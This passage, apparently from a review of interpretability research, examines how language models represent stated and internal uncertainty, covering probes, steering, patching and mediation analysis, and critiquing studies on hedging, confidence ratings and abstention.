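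Unbalanced data can distort the angle between the directions estimated for hedging and unanswerability. Suppose a hedge shifts an activation by (2, 0) and an unanswerable question shifts it by (0, 2), at right angles. With balanced data, differences in means recover exactly these directions. If 80% of the hedged prompts but only 20% of the certain prompts contain unanswerable questions, the difference in means becomes (2, 1.2) for the hedge and (1.2, 2) for the unanswerable question. The cosine between them is then 0.88, so the two directions look nearly the same. With the opposite imbalance, the cosine would be −0.88.

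Too little data has a different effect and makes directions look more separate than they are. A probe's weights include noise from the particular examples in its training set, and in thousands of dimensions the noise in two probes is nearly always at right angles. The researcher can measure this by splitting each dataset in half and finding a direction from each half. If A₁ and A₂ come from the halves of one dataset, and B₁ and B₂ from the halves of another, a rough correction is

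corrected cosine = cos(A₁, B₁) / √[cos(A₁, A₂) × cos(B₁, B₂)].

If the directions from the two halves of each dataset have a cosine of only 0.25 with each other, and A₁ and B₁ have a cosine of 0.2, the corrected cosine is 0.8. The true angle would then be about 37 degrees, although the raw angle is 78 degrees.

Steering is the third comparison and the only one that involves the model's behaviour. The researcher adds the marker direction to the model's activations while it answers questions with no marker in the prompt. If the model hedges more but gets as many answers right, the direction affects its wording but not its knowledge. Adding random directions of the same length shows how much of the change would come from any disturbance of that size.

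### Directions for being right

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, compared directions for internal uncertainty across 16 datasets, from trivia and school science to maths and programming. For each dataset and each layer of nine models, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer would be right. At the best layer for each dataset, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B were correct on 58% to 76% of new questions from the same dataset. Most of that model's probes did little better than guessing on other datasets. The directions for different datasets were nearly at right angles to each other at the layer for which they report cosines.

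The researchers conclude that models learn several types of uncertainty. Maths was an exception. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on any one of three sets of word problems also predicted errors on the other two. Probes also transferred better between datasets in models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests.

Noise could explain part of the separation. Cohen and colleagues don't compare probes trained on two halves of the same dataset, so it is unclear how close to a right angle two estimates of the same direction would be. They also report no margins of error, arguing that they use so many models and datasets that statistical error is negligible. But using more datasets doesn't make any single probe more precise, and for the smallest model, accuracy at the best layer was 44% on one maths dataset, which is worse than guessing.

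Braun and colleagues' transfer results also suggest this, since their linear probes lost far more performance on other benchmarks than differences in means did. Much of what looks specific to a dataset may therefore be noise in the probes. The transfer among the maths sets is stronger evidence, because noise can't create a shared direction, though it can hide one.

### A direction for sounding unsure

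The evidence favours a more general direction for stated confidence. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, asked three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters trivia questions and told them to hedge when unsure. Another language model scored how decisive each answer sounded. The researchers then took the difference in mean activations between the questions with the most hesitant answers and those with the most decisive, using the last token of each question, before the model had written anything.

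In the middle and later layers, the directions from three trivia datasets had high cosine similarity. Adding the direction from one dataset made answers to the other two more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more decisive. To check that the scoring model wasn't responsible for these results, the researchers found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B another way, by comparing answers with phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". This direction had the same effect.

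The hesitant and decisive answers come from different questions, though, and the questions with hesitant answers are probably harder. The direction may so reflect both the model's readiness to hedge and the difficulty of the question. Comparing hesitant and decisive answers to equally difficult questions would separate the two.

Ji and colleagues measured internal uncertainty separately, as *semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated how evenly the answers were spread across the groups. The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten differ. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between semantic entropy and stated uncertainty was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things.

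The last figure makes stated uncertainty and semantic entropy look more independent than they are. If a model replies "I don't know" ten times, all ten replies have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is zero even though stated uncertainty is at its highest. Llama did this on 31% of the PopQA questions but on only 1% and 3% of the questions in the other two datasets. The researchers recognise this as a flaw in the measure. The correlations also compare scores, and the paper doesn't report the angle between the direction for stated uncertainty and one for semantic entropy, so it doesn't establish whether the two are separate in the activations.

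The researchers used the mismatch between the two to detect *hallucinations*, defined here as wrong answers that the model gives instead of declining to answer. A classifier with both measures had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by between half a point and 22 points. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, where the AUROC rose from 53% to 75%, but stated uncertainty alone reached 76%. Part of this success follows from the definition, because a refusal never counts as a hallucination. A measure of stated uncertainty can therefore get many cases right just by detecting refusals, and Qwen refused 37% of these questions.

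They also tried to correct the mismatch by steering. When an answer looked like a hallucination, they added the direction with a strength of

α = normalised semantic entropy − stated uncertainty,

limited to a range from zero to a fixed maximum. Averaged over the datasets, Llama's confident wrong answers fell from 32% to 22%. Right answers fell from 49% to 46%, and refusals rose from 19% to 28%, so the model mostly became more cautious. On Natural Questions, the direction cut confident wrong answers from 40% to 26%, while random vectors only cut them to 35%. On TriviaQA the reduction was from 23% to 19%, and random vectors achieved about three quarters of it.

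### Stated confidence beside correctness

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compare the two directions. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly base versions without instruction tuning. In one prompt they asked a model to solve a problem, and in another they asked it only to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it could. In Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. The cosine between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer.

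Since a cosine this low could be due to noise, a further test in the paper is more convincing. The researchers found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence, then removed one set from the activations and trained the probe for the other again:

| Directions removed | What the probe for stated confidence kept | What the probe for accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ten for accuracy | 96–99% | about 0% |
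| Ten for stated confidence | about 0% | 72–96% |

The percentages are shares of the variation that the probe explained before the removal, and the ranges cover different layers. Each set contained nearly all the information a linear probe could use to predict that set's property, and little of the information needed to predict the other. At some layers, though, removing stated confidence reduced the accuracy probe's performance by more than a quarter, so the separation is incomplete.

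Miao and Ungar also report that the relationship changes sign depending on the task. They calculated the difference in means between high and low confidence, and the same difference for accuracy. The cosine between the two reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for a rating and a solution together. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem distorts the rating.

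Two details make that explanation doubtful. The combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and according to the paper, the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The paper also doesn't describe balancing confident and unconfident cases by accuracy. If the combined prompt led the model to give higher ratings to problems it then got wrong, that imbalance alone could make the cosine negative, as in the example with (2, 1.2).

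Their steering experiment comes closest to involving doubt in the prompt. To get a wide range of ratings for the same question, they used 11 versions of the prompt. Ten ended in a note, for example that the model was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. For each question, they then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. This controls for the question but, contrary to what they say, it doesn't control for how the prompt is phrased. Because the phrasing differs between versions, the resulting direction may partly represent the words of the notes.

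That direction also worked well on new questions. When the researchers steered with a direction found on maths problems, Llama's average stated confidence on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 4% at the strongest negative setting and 76% at the strongest positive one. Qwen's rose only from 58% to 69%. The researchers then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each rating, which lowered the expected calibration error on maths from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. A researcher can therefore read one signal and adjust the other. But the notes are instructions for how the model should rate itself, whereas the doctor's "may" expresses somebody else's doubt about a diagnosis.

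### From "might" to "I don't know"

A model can also state its uncertainty in several forms, which might have different causes inside the model. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested three forms in Qwen3-4B with 450 short stories. In a typical story, a pencil is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the pencil must be in the third, but if it rules out only one, the pencil might be in either of the other two. The prompts contain no hedges and differ in whether the facts settle the answer. The certain versions also name one more box than the uncertain ones.

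The model answered with too much certainty in 14% of the unsettled stories when it replied in its own words, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers looked for the cause with *transcoders*, networks that imitate part of a layer and break its output into many *features*, few of which are active at once. They selected 20 features that were more active in unsettled stories and pushed the model towards "might" or "could" and away from "is" or "did". Multiplying these features by 2.5 corrected the model's answers in 32 of 34 stories where it had been wrongly certain. Suppressing them in stories where it had rightly expressed uncertainty cut correct answers from 99% to 0%. Suppressing 20 features for certainty changed nothing, which suggests that the model answers with certainty by default and a few features override this.

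The researchers chose the features for their effect on "might", so testing them on other forms of stated uncertainty is more informative. Tripling the features turned 30 of 82 wrongly certain answers into "I don't know", but corrected only one of 241 errors on the numerical scale. Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute this to the model already giving a rating of 5 an average probability of 95%, but the experiment can't rule out that ratings depend on other features. The researchers also boosted the features only where the model had been wrong, so the tests don't show how many rightly certain answers the same boost would make uncertain.

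Finally, they tested the features on the probable and improbable events from Lepori and colleagues' study, with 70 questions of each kind. For probable events such as starting a fire with kindling, answers moved from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain", and stronger boosts had no further effect. For improbable events such as chopping a carrot with a sword, answers became more uncertain as the boost grew. The features therefore also affect how the model talks about events outside the stories, and their effect depends on how likely the event is. These results are consistent with a general mechanism for expressing doubt that works together with a separate estimate of likelihood, but they are weak evidence for it because they come from one small model without a reasoning trace.

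### The hedges that models choose

If stated confidence has its own direction, a model's hedges may be a poor guide to its internal uncertainty. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*. They expected a model to use a marker such as "perhaps" consistently, but not necessarily as a person would. For each sentence a model wrote, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured internal confidence as the share of those answers that didn't contradict the sentence. A marker's value is the average internal confidence of the sentences that contain it.

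Here are the results for five of the models. "Error" is the average gap between a marker's value and the confidence of new sentences that contain it. The rank correlation measures how closely markers keep the same order across datasets.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
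| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The markers' values carry over less well to other datasets, where the error roughly doubles for four of the five models. The markers keep a similar order across datasets when the absence of a hedge counts as one of them, as it did in Liu and Cohan's analysis. Without it, the correlation falls sharply in four of the models. Those models distinguish hedging from not hedging fairly consistently, but they distinguish "perhaps" from "probably" much less consistently. Within a dataset, the markers' values were also close together, with a standard deviation of 8% to 29% of the average, depending on the model.

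This experiment measures internal confidence from repeated answers, not activations, so it can't show that the directions differ. Separate directions would produce this pattern, but so could a single direction combined with poorly chosen words.

### Misleading text

The hedged sentence in the crossed test is irrelevant to the question. Relevant text can also shift internal uncertainty, and can do so in the wrong direction. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, gave three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They asked each question with no passage, with a correct passage and with a passage that another model had rewritten to contain a plausible falsehood. They sampled 15 answers each time and looked at the questions that a model mostly answered correctly with no passage but mostly incorrectly with the misleading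 one.

They calculated uncertainty from the *logits*, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. For the K highest logits a₁ to a_K at one token,

uncertainty = K / Σ (aₖ + 1).

High scores count as evidence, so they lower the uncertainty. In one example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. Applying the formula to the five logits they print gives these results:

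| Text before the question | Five logits | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.62, 25.87, 25.75, 20.35, 4.56 | 0.045 |
| A claim that "Oliver Trump" won in 2024 | 45.28, 32.04, 30.40, 28.60, 8.33 | 0.033 |
| A request to think about who won in 2024 | 23.25, 21.00, 19.75, 19.00, 10.46 | 0.051 |

The false claim lowered the uncertainty by about a quarter, and the model repeated the claim. The same happened across the selected questions. All three models gave wrong answers after a misleading passage with at least as much confidence as their earlier right ones, and usually more. A model that detected a conflict between the passage and its knowledge should have become less certain.

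The size of the effect is hard to judge. Adding 10 to every logit would lower the first figure in the table from 0.045 to 0.031 without changing the probabilities. In the example, the probabilities did become more concentrated, because the gap between the two highest logits grew from 5 to 13. For the full comparison, the researchers averaged only the most certain tokens in each answer, which may include words copied from the passage. They also selected questions on which the model had followed the passage, so the result doesn't describe misleading text in general.

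They then trained probes to detect wrong answers, and most of these probes did better than scores based on output probabilities. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of 79%, against 59% for the average log probability. But these tests used other questions, without misleading passages, so they don't show that a probe would have detected the confident errors. There is reason to doubt that it would, because Tran's probe became much less accurate once a user had argued for a wrong answer.

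The false passages contained no systematic hedges or strengtheners, so the result concerns what a text claims. The result matters for marker experiments because a direction trained on right and wrong answers may partly represent how strongly the prompt supports an answer. Adding a marker such as "certainly" could then lower the measured uncertainty whether or not the claim is true.

### One dimension or several

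A single dimension of uncertainty doesn't explain why a model keeps most of its information about accuracy after researchers remove ten directions for stated confidence. If a model had only one such dimension, a direction found from one kind of doubt should work for the others. That would explain why the direction Ji and colleagues found works on three datasets, and why features chosen for "might" also produce "I don't know", but both results are about stated uncertainty.

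Partly independent dimensions easily explain that result and the loose connection between a model's hedges and its internal confidence. They would also explain Cohen and colleagues' results across datasets, but so would noisy probes. Finding two separate directions is generally weaker evidence than finding a shared one, because small datasets and poor measures both make directions look more separate. U-Space's four categories of doubt don't help settle the question, because Braun and colleagues set the categories' directions at right angles by design.

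The evidence best fits a fairly general direction for expressing doubt that is largely separate from the model's information about whether it is right. It is unclear how many directions that information takes up. The type of model may also matter, since Miao and Ungar found the separation in base models, and Cohen and colleagues found that probes transfer better after instruction tuning. Measuring the directions for both kinds of uncertainty in the base and tuned versions of the same model would show whether tuning brings them together.

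None of these studies compares a direction for markers in the prompt with the directions for internal uncertainty and stated confidence. Miao and Ungar's notes mix the prompt's wording with the model's rating, and the stories about boxes vary the facts instead of the marker. If the marker's direction is close to the one for stated confidence and far from the one for accuracy, the doctor's "may" might change only how the model words its diagnosis. If it is close to the direction for internal uncertainty, the word might also change the probability the model assigns to a heart attack.

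## Changing the internal state and measuring the answer

The angle between two directions can suggest that a model stores two kinds of doubt separately, but it can't show that the model uses either of them. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how confident Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would say it was in an answer. They probed the activations at the line break after the answer and at the next token. The probes succeeded at both, but changing the activations affected the model's stated confidence only at the line break.

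The experiments in this section target a model's confidence in its own answers, its tendency to decline questions, or unrelated properties such as the language it writes in. None of them targets a marker in the prompt.

### Three ways to change an activation

In the invented example from the first section, the plain ECG sentence had the activation (2, 1), the hedged one had (2, 4), and the difference in means was (1, 3). Dividing this direction by its length, √10, gives a unit direction v of about (0.32, 0.95).

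Steering adds a multiple of v:

h′ = h + αv.

The same α matters less in a late layer, where activations are longer, so researchers often set the dose as a fraction f of the activation's length:

h′ = h + f‖h‖v.

The plain activation has a length of √5, or 2.24. A dose of 10% therefore adds 0.224v and gives (2.07, 1.21). Adding the whole difference of (1, 3), as in the first section, would be a dose of 141%.

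Removal subtracts the component along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

For the hedged activation, h·v is 14/√10, or 4.43, and subtracting 4.43v leaves (0.6, −0.2). The plain activation has a component of 1.58, and removing it leaves (1.5, −0.5). Both components are now zero, and the plain activation's was originally 1.58, so removal doesn't turn a hedged activation into a plain one. A gentler version sets every activation's component to the average, here 3.48, instead of zero.

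Patching copies in the activation from another run, which requires prompts that line up token by token. The table shows all of these changes:

| Intervention | Plain (2, 1) becomes | Hedged (2, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10% of the activation's length | (2.07, 1.21) | (2.14, 4.42) |
| Remove the direction | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.6, −0.2) |
| Set the direction to its average | (2.6, 2.8) | (1.7, 3.1) |
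| Patch from the other sentence | (2, 4) | (2, 1) |

Researchers often patch into a run that they have deliberately damaged, for example by replacing the important words with an average of other words. They restore one activation from the undamaged run and calculate how much of the original behaviour returns:

recovery = (patched − damaged) / (undamaged − damaged).

If a model's stated confidence is 0.85 normally, 0.05 after the damage and 0.25 after the patch, recovery is 0.20/0.80 = 25%.

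A successful patch shows that one activation carries enough information to restore part of the behaviour. Successful steering shows that moving along a direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. Removing the direction tests for reliance, and removal can have no effect even where steering works. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports both tests for a direction that separates English from Chinese in small Qwen models. Adding the direction at layer 18 made nearly all of the output Chinese. When the model was already writing Chinese, removing the direction in the early and middle layers had no effect, and the Chinese share of the output stayed at 0.89. Removing it in layer 24, the last layer, cut the share to 0.18. Later layers may restore the direction when it is removed earlier.

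### Choosing the layer, the token and the dose

Each of these choices can make an effect appear or disappear. As with probes, the researcher should therefore make the choices on one set of questions and measure the effect on another.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, steered Qwen3-4B at every layer with ten doses to control *abstention*, which means declining to answer. For questions that were too ambiguous to answer, they used minimal pairs such as "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" and the same question about "the 2006 film". They calculated each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others. Steering the middle layers had the strongest effects, while steering the early layers often made the text incoherent. They plotted the effect against the dose at whichever layer had the largest effect, and choosing the layer this way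 probably makes those curves somewhat too steep.

Directions from minimal pairs changed abstention more than directions from questions collected separately, at every dose compared. This is useful for marker studies because if two sets of sentences also differ in topic or style, part of the dose changes those instead. The results concern questions that lack information, questions about invented things, and harmful requests, so they don't show how a hedge in the prompt would work.

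Researchers choose how many tokens to steer as well as which ones. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered varying shares of the tokens in Gemma 2 2B to make its text less toxic. Steering more tokens made the text more repetitive and raised its perplexity. When fewer tokens were steered, the best dose for each was usually larger. A dose is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports which tokens received it.

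There is no standard size for a dose. Kumaran and colleagues used 6% and 15% of the activation's length in their study of stated confidence. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) steered a small Qwen model towards acknowledging a user's work instead of offering feedback. It used doses of 50% and 100% of the average activation length, at the last token only. The share of suitable replies rose from 65% without steering to 82% at the lower dose and 98% at the higher one. At 150% the replies stopped making sense, and the study excluded that dose.

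One possible rule is to take the largest dose at which the effect is still rising steadily, as *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) does. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau derived from theory that the effect can rise and then fall as the dose increases, and they confirmed their predictions on eleven language models. Testing a single dose can therefore miss an effect entirely.

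### Telling a specific effect from damage

Suppose a researcher steers a model along a direction for hedging and gets these invented results:

| Dose | Hedged replies | Hedged replies, random direction | Sums solved correctly | Replies that repeat themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 12% | 31% | 90% | 1% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 91% | 1% |
| 5% | 48% | 30% | 91% | 1% |
| 10% | 66% | 32% | 89% | 2% |
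| 20% | 71% | 45% | 74% | 12% |
| 40% | 35% | 40% | 20% | 70% |

Between −10% and 10%, hedging follows the sign and size of the dose, the random direction has almost no effect, and the model can still do arithmetic. At 20%, the random direction also produces hedges, so part of the increase comes from disturbing the model, and a researcher who tried only this dose would overestimate the effect of the direction being tested. At 40%, most replies are repetitive and the hedging rate falls almost to where it started, so a researcher who tried only this dose might conclude that the direction has nothing to do with hedging.

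The random direction must have the same length as the real one. In *Steering the Language Axis*, the language direction raised the Chinese share of the output to 0.994, while random directions of equal length raised it to only 0.027. Itai and colleagues found no effect from random vectors. On TriviaQA, however, random vectors produced most of the effect that Ji and colleagues found.

A random direction can also be too weak a control. Activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along most others, and a random direction mostly points where they vary little. A useful second control is a direction that comes from real text but has nothing to do with certainty, such as the difference between activations on sentences about ECGs and sentences about X-rays. If that direction also makes the model hedge, the effect isn't specific to doubt.

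Researchers need to measure fluency separately, because a damaged reply can still contain the word they are counting. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2026) steered many behaviours and found an average coherence score of 49, compared with about 88 for ordinary prompting. Accuracy on the main task is a less clear sign of damage, because a useful intervention may also change it. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 1B did better on common-sense and maths questions as steering strength increased, but began to do worse at the highest strength. Accuracy on an unrelated task is a better test for damage, because the intervention shouldn't affect it.

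The prompt can also hide the effect of steering. *TRAPSBench* (2026) steered a video question-answering model towards abstaining. With the standard prompt, abstention on the control questions rose only from 0% to 1%. With a prompt that included guidance, the same steering raised it from 11% to 54%. A direction that seems to have no effect may have one when the prompt makes the behaviour a realistic option.

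### Where a confidence rating comes from

Kumaran and colleagues used most of these methods to find out when a model forms the confidence it states. They gave Gemma a trivia question and its earlier answer, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model might work out its confidence only when asked, at the colon that ends the prompt, or it might already have assessed the answer by the line break that follows the answer, and later retrieve that assessment.

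The request for a rating comes after the line break, so the model can't have computed the activation there in response to it.

To find a direction for confidence, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 25 answers with the lowest rating from the average for 25 with the highest. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction doesn't simply separate right from wrong. Another language model checked the answers and found no hedges in them. The researchers then steered the model toward higher and lower confidence on 200 other questions. Ratings rose and fell as expected when they steered at the line break or the colon. The effect peaked in layers 21–25 of 62 at the line break and in layers 30–35 at the colon. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break, at an earlier colon in the instructions, or at the colon just before the answer.

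The patching experiment started with answers that the model had rated highly and replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which lowered the ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation gave −1.4%, or no recovery. Restoring the colon's activation in the late layers recovered almost all of it, as expected, because the model computes its rating directly from that activation.

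The restored activation at the line break might have carried the answer itself rather than an assessment of it. So the researchers also swapped line-break activations between different questions, matched for length. When a question with a high rating received the activation from one with a low rating, its rating fell. When a low-rated question received the activation from a high-rated one, its rating rose. Both shifts were larger than those between questions with similar ratings, and the effect peaked in layer 26.

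Finally, they stopped particular tokens from reading others, across 12 layers at a time. For this they used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked path | Ratings that changed, at most |
|---|---|
| Colon reads the line break | about 21% |
| Colon reads the question and answer | about 10% |
| Colon reads the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| Line break reads the answer | about 20% |

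Cutting the colon off from the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the model doesn't seem to reassess the answer when it gives the rating. Cutting the line break off from the answer had its largest effect in layers 22–28, while cutting the colon off from the line break had its largest effect in layers 30–36.

Kumaran and colleagues treat this order as evidence that the model stores its confidence and retrieves it later. The order alone is weak evidence, because anything that travels from the line break to the colon must leave the line break before it reaches the colon. Steering and swaps at the line break succeeded, however, and cutting the colon off from the answer had no effect. Together, these results are more convincing and make it unlikely that the model starts its assessment only when asked.

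It is less certain that the line break contains a finished confidence rating. It might instead contain information about how familiar the question is, or how well the answer fits it, which later layers might turn into a rating. The swaps can't rule this out, since questions with high ratings are probably also more familiar. The stored information does go beyond a summary of output probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and the line break's activation explained a further 38%.

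Information about the answer also reaches the rating by routes other than the line break. In the longer prompt with ten named ratings, blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings. When only the line break could still attend to it, 40% still changed.

The researchers conclude that models assess their answers automatically while writing them. In these experiments, however, Gemma was reading answers it had already written, and the prompt began by introducing a question and Gemma's earlier answer. When Gemma originally wrote the answers, its prompt had opened with the instructions for rating confidence. A more direct test would measure the internal state at the line break while a model answers a prompt that never mentions confidence.

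The 15% dose also went slightly beyond what the model normally produces, although the paper describes all its interventions as within the natural range. In 95% of comparisons, the line-break activations for two different questions have a cosine of at least 0.998. Steering at 15% lowered the cosine with the original activation to between 0.992 and 0.994. General damage is still unlikely to explain the change in rating, because the same dose moved the next token's activation about as far without changing the rating. The 6% dose stayed within the natural range and also worked.

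The patching and swap results at the line break held for Qwen2.5-7B and for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. But in Magistral, replacing the activation at the line break with an average had no effect. The reasoning trace also contained information about confidence, especially at its end, and the model could presumably use that instead. So a model may use an activation even if removing it has no effect, because the same information may be available elsewhere.

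### Steering the decision to answer

These experiments changed what a model says about its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence also affects what it does. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each, in up to four phases:

| Phase | The model's choices | What the phase tests |
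|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four options | Confidence before abstaining is possible |
| 2 | Four options, or abstain | Whether that confidence predicts abstention |
| 3 | The same, with steering (Gemma only, 500 questions) | Whether changing the activations changes abstention |
| 4 | Answer only if confidence is above a stated threshold | Whether the model follows a new rule |

The main measure of internal uncertainty was the probability of the chosen option in phase 1, adjusted to match accuracy. Every model abstained more often in phase 2 when its phase 1 confidence was lower. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, compared with about 38% for Gemma. In phase 4, raising the threshold increased abstention, and phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions the models declined.

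For the steering, the researchers took questions that Gemma had answered correctly in phase 2. They ranked them by a margin,

m = probability of the best option − probability of abstaining,

and subtracted the average activation of 25 questions with low margins from that of 25 with high ones. They added or subtracted this direction at the last token before the answer, with doses from 1.5% to 6% of the activation's length. Averaged over layers 30–40, abstention was 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Without steering it was about 28%.

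As Gemma answered more questions, the share of its answers that were right fell slightly, from 59.2% to 53.7% between these two extremes. Out of 100 questions, it would give about 20 right and 14 wrong answers when it answered least often, and 50 right and 43 wrong when it answered most often. So about half of the extra answers were right, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers compared steered runs with unsteered ones and don't describe a control that used a random direction. However, general damage to the model is unlikely to make abstention rise with one sign of the dose and fall with the other. A bigger problem is how they chose the direction. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, and the activation comes from the token where the model is about to choose, so the direction may partly represent choosing to abstain. Adding it would then change abstention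 even if the model's confidence in the other four options had no effect.

### What the mediation analysis measures

*Mediation analysis* estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Kumaran and colleagues considered two steps. Steering might change the model's confidence, or it might change the policy that decides how much confidence is enough to answer. They measured the change in confidence as

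M₁ = change in the best option's probability − change in the probability of abstaining.

For the policy, they fitted two curves relating the best option's probability to abstention, one without steering and one with it. M₂ is the difference between the two curves at the same probability.

They then used regressions to estimate how strongly steering changes each step and how strongly each step changes the log odds of abstaining. Multiplying the two estimates gives the effect through that step. Steering changed the log odds of abstaining by −0.82 per unit of dose. Of this, −0.55 (67.1%) went through confidence and −0.22 (26.2%) went through the policy. The researchers conclude that steering works mainly by shifting confidence from abstaining to the four answers.

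That conclusion is close to being true by definition. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than the best answer. For example, the best answer might have a probability of 0.40 and abstaining 0.25. If steering changes these to 0.30 and 0.35, M₁ is −0.10 − 0.10 = −0.20. The margin between them falls from 0.15 to −0.05, and the model abstains. Because M₁ is the change in the margin that determines whether Gemma abstains, it will explain much of the steering effect whatever caused the probabilities to change.

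The percentages also can't be read as shares of a whole. Together the two paths account for 93.3% of the total, but a direct effect of −0.32 remains, equal to another 39%. The parts add up to more than 100% because the model works with log odds, as the researchers acknowledge. A stronger analysis would measure confidence separately from the choice, for example by asking the steered model to answer without an option to abstain.

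### Confidence in an answer and doubt in a prompt

A later study avoids part of this problem. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer and rate their confidence before any mention of abstaining. The models then saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or reply "I don't know". Across four models and two question sets, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The typical gap was 13 points of AUROC for ratings in words, but only about 2 points for confidence based on output probabilities.

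Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 31B along a direction specific to stated confidence, taken from activations recorded before the option to abstain appeared. This changed how often the model abstained, which supports the claim that a confidence-related state affects the decision. The change is also harder to explain as the effect of steering toward a particular option. But the state may represent how ready the model is to commit to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right, so researchers who steer "confidence" need to check which of these they have changed.

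All three studies come from Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemma models. Their steering experiments use Gemma and, for stated confidence, Qwen. In the main experiments that changed activations, the models gave a short rating or choice without reasoning first.

The studies also intervene only on a model's confidence in its own answer, so they don't show whether a marker in the prompt, such as the doctor's "may", would change the activation at the line break after that answer or affect the answer by some other route. Kumaran and colleagues similarly note that they didn't test whether telling a model to respond "uncertainly" or "confidently" would change what it stores after the answer, or only how it uses it to produce a rating.

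## Following the effect through a chain of reasoning

Most of the steering experiments so far ended in a single rating or choice. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a hedge in the prompt could affect any of them. The studies in this section measure or change the model's own uncertainty while it reasons, and none varies a marker in the prompt. One also writes hedged sentences into the reasoning trace, which is the closest test so far of how a marker affects the steps that follow it.

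### What to measure

Suppose that a reasoning model diagnoses the same patient many times after the plain ECG sentence and many times after the hedged one, with these invented results:

| Measure | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a backtracking word after an answer proposal | 55% | 65% |
| Answer proposals per trace | 4 | 6 |
| Trace length in tokens | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Traces whose final answer differs from the first one proposed | 8% | 9% |
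| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The hedge makes this model check its diagnosis more often but rarely changes the diagnosis, and accuracy stays the same.

Cheng and colleagues collected about 9,400 traces that show how these measures behave. They used three open models with 32 billion parameters each: Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3, and R1 Distill, a Qwen model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek R1. The questions came from three maths benchmarks (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500) and two multiple-choice ones (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro). The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average, usually the same one each time. Even on AIME, a hard maths competition, Olmo proposed only one answer in 107 of its 113 traces, repeating it nearly ten times on average.

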